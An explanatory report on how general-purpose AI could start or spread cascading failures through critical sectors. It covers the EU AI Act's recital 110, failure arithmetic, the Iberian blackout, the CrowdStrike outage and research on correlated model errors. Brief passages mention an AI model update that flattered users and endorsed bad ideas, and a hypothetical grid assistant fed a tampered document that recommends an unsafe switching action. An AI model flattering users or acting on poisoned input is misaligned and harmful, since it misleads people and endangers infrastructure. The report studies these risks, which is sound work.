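# Cascading failures from general-purpose AI: how disruption could spread through critical sectors and how the risk is assessed

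## What the AI Act means by a chain reaction

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence in which one failure causes others, which then cause more. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, lists cascades among the risks of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many different products. The Act uses the term "chain reaction" for a cascade in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs before its articles.

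The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks from general-purpose AI models, starting with actual or foreseeable harm through "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors" and damage to public health and safety. The list also includes the capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure", as an effect of giving models tools. The last risk is that a single event could set off "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects", which might reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

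The odd phrase "domain activity" presumably means a field of activity, such as air travel or retail banking. The item sets no minimum size for a chain reaction. A whole city, field or community is the upper limit, so a smaller chain reaction also fits if its effects are considerable. The first event doesn't have to involve AI. A general-purpose model has to play some part, because the recital concerns risks that such models could pose, but the wording allows the model either to start the chain reaction or only to spread it further. A faulty model update that stopped a port would fit. An ordinary power cut would probably fit too if it spread further than usual because AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools or other software) reacted badly to it.

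### What a recital does

The articles of an EU regulation create rights and duties, while the recitals give the legislators' reasons for them. Under the EU's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for drafting legislation, drafters must write recitals in non-mandatory language and keep binding rules out of them. The reasons let people see how an institution exercised its powers and allow the Court of Justice to review what it did.

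In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force. It cannot be used to depart from the articles or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The company Deutsches Milch-Kontor had exported cheese to Yugoslavia in January 1990, declared it as Gouda and collected an export refund. In 1995 the Hamburg customs office demanded the money back because it considered the cheese raw material for processing, not commercial Gouda. The German court hearing the case noticed a recital that seemed to support the customs office, because it described the refund as one for cheese that people would eat directly. The Court of Justice ruled that cheese for processing could still earn the refund if it fitted one of the product codes in the rules.

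Recitals matter more where an article is ambiguous. In *Ziolkowski* (2011), a case about residence rights, the same court used recitals to work out the purpose of the EU's Citizenship Directive.

Recital 110 has the same standing. It doesn't oblige any company to study chain reactions, but it bears on the meaning of "systemic risk", a term that Article 3 defines broadly and on which the duties of the leading AI developers depend. The recital would weigh against a company's claim that the definition leaves out cascades altogether. If a regulator stretched the definition to cover a cascade that didn't meet its written conditions, the cheese judgment would weigh against that reading.

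### The wording from Hiroshima

The phrase predates the AI Act. The recital presents its closing list as risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and the last item matches a text issued in October 2023 by the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large advanced democracies. That text, the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, is voluntary for companies. The Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* page places the code and a set of guiding principles within a wider policy framework. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates principles from the same process to 30 October 2023.

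The first of the eleven actions in the Hiroshima text is to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life. It lists seven risks that developers should consider when testing, and the chain reaction is the last. Recital 110 repeats that item word for word, including the phrase "domain activity". The infrastructure item changed slightly. The Hiroshima text includes it among risks to health and safety, whereas the recital lists it separately as an effect of interaction and tool use.

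The sentence after the Hiroshima list commits developers to work with "relevant actors across sectors" on these risks, "in particular systemic risks". The recital has no equivalent, and this is the closest either text comes to describing what anyone should do about a cascade. Involving other sectors makes sense because an AI company can't know on its own which clinics depend on which water main.

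Neither text defines "chain reaction" or gives an example. Several neighbouring items give more detail. The one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks mentions lower barriers to making weapons, and the one on cyberattacks mentions the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, illustrates systemic risk with weapons development, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. These examples all come from recital 110, but the document omits the chain reaction.

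### Providers, operators and systemic risk

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a public body can also be a provider, and so can an organization that offers its model for free.

Most of the organisations that a cascade would hurt are operators in the ordinary sense, rather than providers. They run power grids, hospitals, railways and payment systems, whether or not they use AI. The Act uses "operator" differently, to cover providers, importers, distributors and others in the AI supply chain, as well as organisations that use AI systems. A water company that has never bought an AI product is an operator in the ordinary sense, and it can still lose its electricity because the grid company relied on one.

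Critical sectors are those whose services society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, health, transport, communications and finance. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "critical infrastructure" by adopting the meaning in a 2022 directive, but it does not define "critical sector".

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the chain of suppliers and users. The impact may come from a model's reach, roughly how widely people use it, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU)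 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It changed the meaning of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two categories of company size, but left the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

A model's reach matters because a flaw that would be a nuisance in one office can become a large event when thousands of organisations encounter it at once. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection of external research on the Act, proposes a way to measure reach. It covers risks, such as those from model biases, that become relevant once a model is widely used.

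### Cascades and common-mode failures

A cascade is a series of failures in which each one causes the next. For example, a driver brakes hard on a dry motorway, the car behind hits the first, and a third car hits the second. A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a part or a weakness, without one causing another to fail. Ten cars that slide off the same icy bend without touching one another fail in this way, because they share the road surface.

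One event can involve both a common cause and a chain reaction. If ice sends five cars spinning on a busy motorway, those five share a common cause, and the traffic behind will then run into them in a chain reaction.

In a hypothetical AI example, several hospitals in a region use the same model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and an update makes it misjudge the same symptom at all of them. This is a common-mode failure. It becomes a cascade when those hospitals divert patients to the one hospital with no link to the model, which then runs out of beds and turns ambulances away. The example fits recital 110's description of a particular event that leads to a chain reaction with effects across a community.

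A simple calculation shows why both kinds of failure are much worse than bad luck. Suppose two clinics each lose their booking system one day in a hundred.

- If the failures are independent, both clinics are down on the same day one day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).
- If both clinics rent the same system, and it fails for both at once, they are down together one day in 100.
- If they have separate systems, but the first clinic's patients overwhelm the second on half the days when the first is down, both are in trouble about one day in 200 (0.01 × 0.5).

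The shared system makes a joint failure a hundred times as likely as it would be by chance, and the overflow of patients makes it about fifty times as likely. It would be hard to tell from the record of bad days alone which of the two was to blame, but they need different remedies. Spare staff at the second clinic would help only with the overflow, and a different supplier would remove only the shared flaw.

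Research on systemic risk does not always separate cascading failures from common-mode failures. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) collects ten definitions of systemic risk from finance, climate research and other fields. One, by the physicist Dirk Helbing, contrasts statistically independent failures with interdependent, "cascading" ones. Common-mode failures fit neither description well, because they are not independent but none of them causes the next.

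The scheme that Hacker and colleagues propose for AI is broader. One level covers the failure of a single widely adopted model and another covers several models failing in sync, and neither requires one failure to set off another. The remaining levels cover models inside large online platforms, where feedback loops can form, and models inside institutions such as government, law enforcement and finance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that shared models could make failures correlated. They argue more broadly that severity depends on safeguards and the capacity to recover as well as on what AI can do.

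### Two meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" has an older meaning in finance, where a systemic risk threatens the financial system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea through the economics of the 1980s and 1990s, a 1990 report on payments between banks, and the creation of the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU watchdog, after the 2008 financial crisis. They quote the economist George Kaufman, who in 2003 defined systemic risk as the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just some of its "individual parts or components". The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, writing in 2008, emphasized the sequence, in which one event "ignites a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". For example, one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, some of those fail too, and eventually sound businesses cannot borrow.

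The Act defines systemic risk by how capable the model is, how large the impact would be, and whether the risk can spread along the value chain, from the model to the products that contain it and on to their users. The definition doesn't require any system to break down. A highly capable model that helped someone make a chemical weapon could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if every bank, grid and hospital kept running. If an old or modest model set off a cascade through a region's hospitals, the event would readily count as systemic in the financial sense but might still fall outside the Act's definition. In the chain-reaction item, the legislators included something very close to the financial meaning of "systemic", although the Act otherwise uses the word differently.

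Hacker and colleagues think the model-centred definition is a mistake. They argue that decades of work on systemic risk have dealt more with interactions between components than with the properties of any single one. They add that older models inside critical systems may be more dangerous than newer ones, because organisations update them poorly. They accept that legislators can have good reasons to put duties on only some models, for instance to spare small companies or to draw a clear line, but they object that the Act builds this practical choice into the meaning of risk.

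According to the Commission's questions and answers, some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 lists cascading effects among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk.

The criticism is largely right about cascades. How far a failure spreads usually depends on the links between services, and those links do not depend on how advanced a model is. The criticism is weaker where the danger comes from what the newest models can do, such as acting on their own as agents or finding security holes.

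General-purpose AI could start or spread a chain reaction in four ways. Many organisations may use the same model and so share its errors. An AI service they depend on may stop working. AI agents may take harmful actions on live systems. AI may also find flaws in widely used software, which attackers can exploit and operators may have to fix in a hurry.

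## How a failure spreads from one critical service to the next

Each of those four routes begins with AI, but the damage can then spread through dependencies, where one service needs another to work.

### Dependencies and buffers

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted dependencies into four kinds:

- Physical: one service needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station needs the coal that trains bring, and the railway needs electricity for its signals.
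- Informational, which Rinaldi and colleagues call "cyber": a service needs data that reach it over a communications network. A grid control room needs readings from distant substations.
- Geographic: two services are so close together that one local event can hit both, like a power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge.
- Logical: the link runs through something else, usually human decisions, prices or laws. If one bank's app stops working, worried customers may empty the cash machines of another.

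A geographic dependency produces a common-mode failure, since the collapse of the bridge would cut both lines at once. A failure can cascade through physical, informational and logical dependencies, which often form loops, as with the railway and the power station. Rinaldi and colleagues gave the example of California's electricity crisis in early 2001, when power cuts disrupted natural gas production, oil refining, fuel pipelines and the pumping of irrigation water. Some power stations burn natural gas, so a shortage of electricity could in turn reduce the supply of fuel for generating it.

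An organisation that queries a general-purpose model over the internet has an informational dependency on that model. It also has an indirect physical dependency, because the data centre that runs the model needs power and cooling. Economists describe many of the same links with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

Most operators keep reserves, so a failure in one service rarely disrupts the services that depend on it immediately. Telephone exchanges have batteries, hospitals have diesel generators, towns have water tanks and pharmacies have stocks of medicine. These reserves work if they last longer than the failure. A hospital with eight hours of diesel needs a delivery halfway through a 16-hour blackout, and that may be hard to arrange because depots and petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel.

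Buffers, such as a day's water stored by a town, also give people time to repair the original fault or move patients before the next service fails. Informational dependencies tend to have the smallest buffers. An air traffic controller can't store the next minute's radar picture, and a clinic can't store a model's answers about patients who haven't arrived yet. Such services need a manual or simpler fallback for when the system fails.

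### Overload

A failure can also spread between parts that do the same job, because when one fails, the others have to take over its work. Suppose four power lines share a load equally, and each has a capacity of 100. A line that exceeds its capacity trips, meaning it disconnects automatically to prevent damage.

If each line carries 70, the total is 280. When one line trips, the other three carry about 93 each and hold. If each line carries 80, the total is 320, and the loss of one line leaves the others with about 107 each. All three then fail. The limit is the load L at which three lines can just carry what four did:

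4L / 3 = 100, so L = 75

Raising the load on each line from 70 to 80 is an increase of only a seventh, but it changes the result of a single fault from a minor repair to a total loss. At 76, every line is still well within its capacity, so the weakness appears only when something trips. Operators also have a constant incentive to let loads rise, because fuller lines earn more from the same equipment.

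Grid operators guard against this with a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one component. The rule doesn't ensure that the grid can survive losing two lines at once, which in the example would require each of the four lines to carry no more than 50. A common-mode failure can therefore set off an overload even on a grid that follows the rule.

In real grids, current divides according to the electrical properties of each line, not in equal shares. Load shifts in a similar way when a hospital closes its emergency department and its patients go to other hospitals. Queues at those hospitals lengthen and care gets worse before they turn anyone away, whereas an overloaded power line disconnects automatically.

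### The propagation ratio

In the overload example, either one line fails or all of them do. Most cascades end somewhere in between, and researchers often describe them with a branching model, in which each failure causes some number of further failures, and those cause more in turn. The propagation ratio, r, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

One initial failure leads on average to r failures in the next round, r² in the round after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the average total is

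1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The average total is 2 failures when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Small changes in r matter most when r is near 1. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average total, from 10 to 5, whereas cutting r from 0.2 to 0.1 hardly changes the total. When r is 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A real cascade then continues until it dies out by chance, somebody stops it, or nothing connected to it is left to fail.

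The average can mislead because individual cascades vary widely in size. The table is based on the assumption that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of independent chance events.

| Propagation ratio | Average total | Chance that the first failure is the only one | Chance of 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | under one in a billion |
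| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 1.7% |
| 1 | no limit | 37% | about 8% |
| 1.2 | no limit | 30% | about 32% |

At a ratio of 0.9, more than half of all cascades stop at one or two failures, but a few very large ones raise the average to ten.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare, but much less rare than typical events would suggest. When r is far below 1, each round is much smaller than the one before, and the cascade soon dies out. The heavy tail appears when r is close to 1, because each round is then about as large as the last on average, and a cascade that has grown by chance has little tendency to shrink again. When r is exactly 1, a cascade of at least 10,000 failures is only about ten times as rare as one of at least 100.

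This makes a dangerous system hard to recognise from its record of everyday failures. As the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of failures that stay isolated falls only from 61% to 37%, while the chance of a very large cascade increases many million times.

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues developed ways to estimate the ratio from the outage logs that power companies already keep. *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data With a Branching Process* (Dobson, 2012) groups the outages by their timing. A gap of more than an hour marks the start of a new cascade, and within a cascade a gap of more than a minute marks a new round. The ratio is the number of outages after the first round of each cascade divided by the total number of outages. If a log held 100 outages in first rounds, 20 in second, 8 in third and 2 in fourth, the ratio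 would be 30/130, or about 0.23.

In the utility's records, the ratio rose in later rounds, which fits the overload example, where every lost line puts more strain on the rest. A single average therefore understates the danger once a cascade is well under way. The method also can't distinguish outages that cause one another from outages that only happen close together. If a storm brings down three lines within half an hour, the log looks like a cascade, although the storm caused all three outages. Spreading failures are still easier to measure within power grids than between sectors, because utilities log the times of thousands of outages to the minute, while failures that cross sectors are rarer and their records are held by different companies.

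### Coupled networks

The branching model leaves out how the links are arranged. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) studied two networks that depend on each other. Their motivating example was Italy's blackout of September 2003, in which power station shutdowns caused parts of the grid's communications control network to fail, which caused more power stations to shut down.

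In a model of two interdependent networks, every node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. The cascade begins when a randomly chosen share of A's nodes fails. Their partners in B stop working, which breaks B into separate clusters. Nodes outside B's largest cluster then stop working too, along with their partners in A, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

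Let p be the share of A's nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node within each network, and P the share of nodes that still work at the end. If links are random, the results are:

- single network: P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), which collapses when p falls below 1/k
- two coupled networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))², which collapse when p falls below about 2.46/k

The square appears because a node must now belong to the main cluster in both networks. With four links per node, the thresholds are 25% for the single network and about 61% for the coupled pair, so the single network holds together in some form until it has lost 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

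Coupled networks also collapse more abruptly. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases, whereas a coupled pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just above its threshold and none just below it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that networks with a few heavily connected hubs, which normally withstand random failures well, become more fragile when coupled than networks whose links are spread evenly.

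Later work found that these results depend heavily on the assumptions. In *Interdependent Networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only some nodes depend on the other network. When that share was small enough, the networks declined gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. The original model also has no buffers, and every cut-off piece in it fails, whereas a hospital or town with its own generator can keep running.

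Links between networks can also help. In *Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks* (2012), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht found that a moderate number of links lets an overloaded network pass some of its load to a neighbour, while too many links let more of the neighbour's overloads spread to it. Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, replaced the abstract nodes with a model of actual power flows and a communications system that helped operators control the grid. More coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case they tested, the opposite of what the simpler model predicts.

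The 61% threshold is therefore not an estimate for any real grid or hospital system. More generally, two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly, even if each would have declined slowly on its own. The risk depends on the number of links between them, the buffers available if those links fail, and whether the networks can also use the links to help each other.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

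At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, gives the findings of a 49-member panel that investigated the blackout under EU law.

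Long power lines that carry little power raise the voltage. Generators and other equipment hold it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If the voltage rises too far, power stations disconnect to prevent damage. They then stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage further for the stations still connected.

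Voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Power had been swinging back and forth across the grid, and the French and Spanish operators damped these swings with an agreed procedure. The procedure worked, but it reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage, though still within the permitted range. Spain had shunt reactors that could lower the voltage by absorbing more reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some during the swings, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

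The rest took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
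| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

Those three initial losses total 2,010 MW. That is about 8% of the Spanish load lost in the blackout, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW.

The panel that investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025 found no single root cause. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which plants disconnect. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, and some conventional plants did not provide the voltage control expected under the rules. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, also lists differences in how operators regulated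 voltage. The panel did not identify AI as a cause.

The grid's automatic defence, load shedding, made no difference. Load shedding cuts off some customers so that the remaining power stations can supply the others. It started as designed in both countries, but it is meant to correct a shortage of power, and the problem was excessive voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. The sequence was almost the reverse of the four-line example, but each failure again made the next one more likely.

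Nothing stopped the cascade within the Iberian peninsula, but it ended at the French border. After the lines to France disconnected, the rest of the European grid kept running normally, except for a brief disruption in a small area of south-west France. Electric trains and metros stopped when the power failed, while many mobile phone masts kept working until their batteries ran out.

Restoration began from power stations that can start without outside electricity. According to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, eight separate sections of Spain's grid were running by 15:30, which allowed a partial reconnection to the European grid. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. A buffer in Spain therefore had to last more than 15 hours to cover the full restoration.

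### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, halted departures across the country for more than four hours. Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. This failure spread through informational dependencies, over a data network that the contractor L3Harris owns and operates for the FAA.

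The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a new router there on 21 October, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). When they returned on 13 November, the router still did not configure properly because the main fibre-optic line had a fault that the technician didn't know about. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and a flood of messages spread through a backup copper line into the wider network.

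The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the FAA statement in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Older equipment could not handle the volume. Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the instability spread to several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. At times the instability affected both the primary and backup lines that controllers use. A backup that shares a network with the main system can fail along with it, and in this case a backup line carried part of the flood.

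The FAA says the ground stop began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time, but ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) lists the first official report of instability at 3:36 and the ground stop order at 3:54. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely because some radar and radio links still worked. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

The FAA halted departures, which kept a communications failure from causing collisions but passed the disruption on to airlines and passengers. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio in *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown* that airlines could need days to return to normal.

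The official explanation changed over the following weeks. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first pointed to a contractor's work on old equipment at a remote site. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The router's maker had already said that the device worked as the installer had configured it, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Bedford testified on 1 December, and *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the FAA still considered the bad installation only the preliminary root cause.

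In the latest official account, from 2 December, Duffy told a Senate panel that a misconfigured router had created a "loop of data" that overwhelmed the network. Duffy also said that L3Harris' technicians at the site lacked the means to monitor it properly. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor. In all of these accounts, work on one router led to a flood of data, but they differ on whether the fault lay mainly with the router's settings, its design, the damaged line or the people who installed it.

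None of them identifies AI as a contributing cause. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack and that officials saw no connection with a Microsoft outage earlier that week. That outage was one of several in November 2026 that prompted arguments about whether AI was to blame.

The flood stopped when L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where investigators had also found excess messages. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. As in Spain, disconnecting parts of the system contained the failure. The Spanish lines had disconnected automatically within seconds, but in the American case people first had to trace the messages, and Duffy blamed L3Harris for taking too long to do so.

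## When many organisations rely on the same model

The Spanish blackout and the American ground stop spread along links between pieces of equipment, but a flaw in a widely used general-purpose model can appear in many organisations at once, even if nothing else connects them. A hospital in Lyon and a freight company in Gdańsk, for example, may share no cables, customers or contractors and still use the same model.

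A faulty update is the simplest way for one model to disrupt many organisations at once. Many organisations reach a model over the internet, so when the provider replaces it, everyone on the current version gets the new one automatically. A flaw can also sit in a model for months until something exposes it everywhere. For example, a model that underrates the seriousness of one combination of symptoms might make only scattered mistakes until a heatwave brings patients with those symptoms to emergency departments across the country on the same afternoon.

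Operators may not know that they rely on the same model, because products with different names can contain it. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) include training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in the AI supply chain. They argue that an attack on that chain can create "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations". In their example, a grid operator's AI assistant draws on a tampered document and recommends an unsafe switching action, which puts stress on neighbouring systems. The example is hypothetical, and they give no measurements to support the argument.

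Faulty changes to general-purpose models have already reached large numbers of users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In August 2025 Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude models to misconfigured servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic said this affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Neither event is known to have started a cascade.

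Simultaneous failures can start a cascade, just as losing two power lines at once can overload a grid that would survive losing either one. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each run at 85% of capacity. If one closes and its patients move to the other nine, those hospitals rise to about 94% and can cope. If a shared fault closes two, the remaining eight would need to run at about 106%. Each hospital could still have passed its own safety review, because reviewers normally assume that neighbouring hospitals are open.

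### The arithmetic of a common cause

Reliability engineers describe such failures with the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. A share b of each system's failures comes from a cause that strikes all the systems together, and the rest are independent. If each of three systems fails with probability p, then

P(all three fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)³

With p = 0.01 and full independence (b = 0), the chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. With b = 0.1 it is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. Nine failures in ten are still independent, yet a joint failure has become a thousand times as likely. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of systems, so adding more of them hardly helps:

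| Number of systems | Chance that all fail, independent | Chance that all fail, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The formula is crude because a real shared flaw may disable some systems and spare others. Engineers estimate b for pumps and valves from decades of maintenance records. No comparable records exist for general-purpose models in critical services, so the 0.1 here is only an illustration.

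### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-measured failure of this kind involved security software, not general-purpose AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. According to the company's root cause analysis, the update needed 21 input fields but Falcon supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory out of bounds. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, this crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again at every restart.

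CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. These included computers at airlines, banks, broadcasters, hospitals and emergency call centres. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, with the largest losses in health care ($1.9 billion) and banking ($1.15 billion).

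Repairs took far longer than the update took to spread. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online on 25 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the crash.

The crashes were a common-mode failure, and in some places a cascade followed. Most US airlines were flying close to normally within a couple of days, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the changes and crews ended up in the wrong cities. Delta estimated its loss at $500 million.

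A faulty model update could be easier to reverse than an update that crashes computers, because the provider could restore the earlier version centrally without anyone having to visit individual machines. But it could also be harder to notice, since a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Anthropic took about a month to start fixing its routing error, partly because the fault was intermittent and affected only some requests.

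### The monoculture argument

A region planted with a single crop is a monoculture, and one disease can destroy all of it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to decision-making software in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own less accurate judgement. Each firm does better individually by using the shared algorithm. But when they all use it, they share its mistakes, and the average quality of the people hired can fall. Even then, a firm that switched back alone would do worse.

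In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured whether systems tend to fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, two systems that each wrongly reject 10% of people would both reject the same 1% of people if they failed independently. If they both reject the same 3%, the ratio is 3. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio in their tests, while sharing a general-purpose base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work to support the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems with common parts fail the same people.

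Both papers deal with decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan, so applying them to failures in power grids or hospitals is an argument by analogy.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An operator who worries about monoculture might simply choose a different model from everyone else. That helps only if different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

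| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

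Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms ranked applicants with randomly assigned language models, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections may be correct, since some applicants are poorly suited to the job.

Newer work has weakened the conclusion. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models can fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. The true figure is 13%, because both models fail more often on the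 hard questions.

Jo and Raghavan's team re-analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong answer is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some similarity remained that seemed to follow the models' origins. On HELM, the team couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method counted their shared weaknesses as question difficulty. The similarity also vanished when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common.

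This criticism matters less for cascades than it first seems, because systems will tend to fail together on a case that is hard for every model, whatever the reason. The reason does affect the remedy. Switching suppliers won't help with a case that every model gets wrong, but an experienced nurse or engineer might find it easy.

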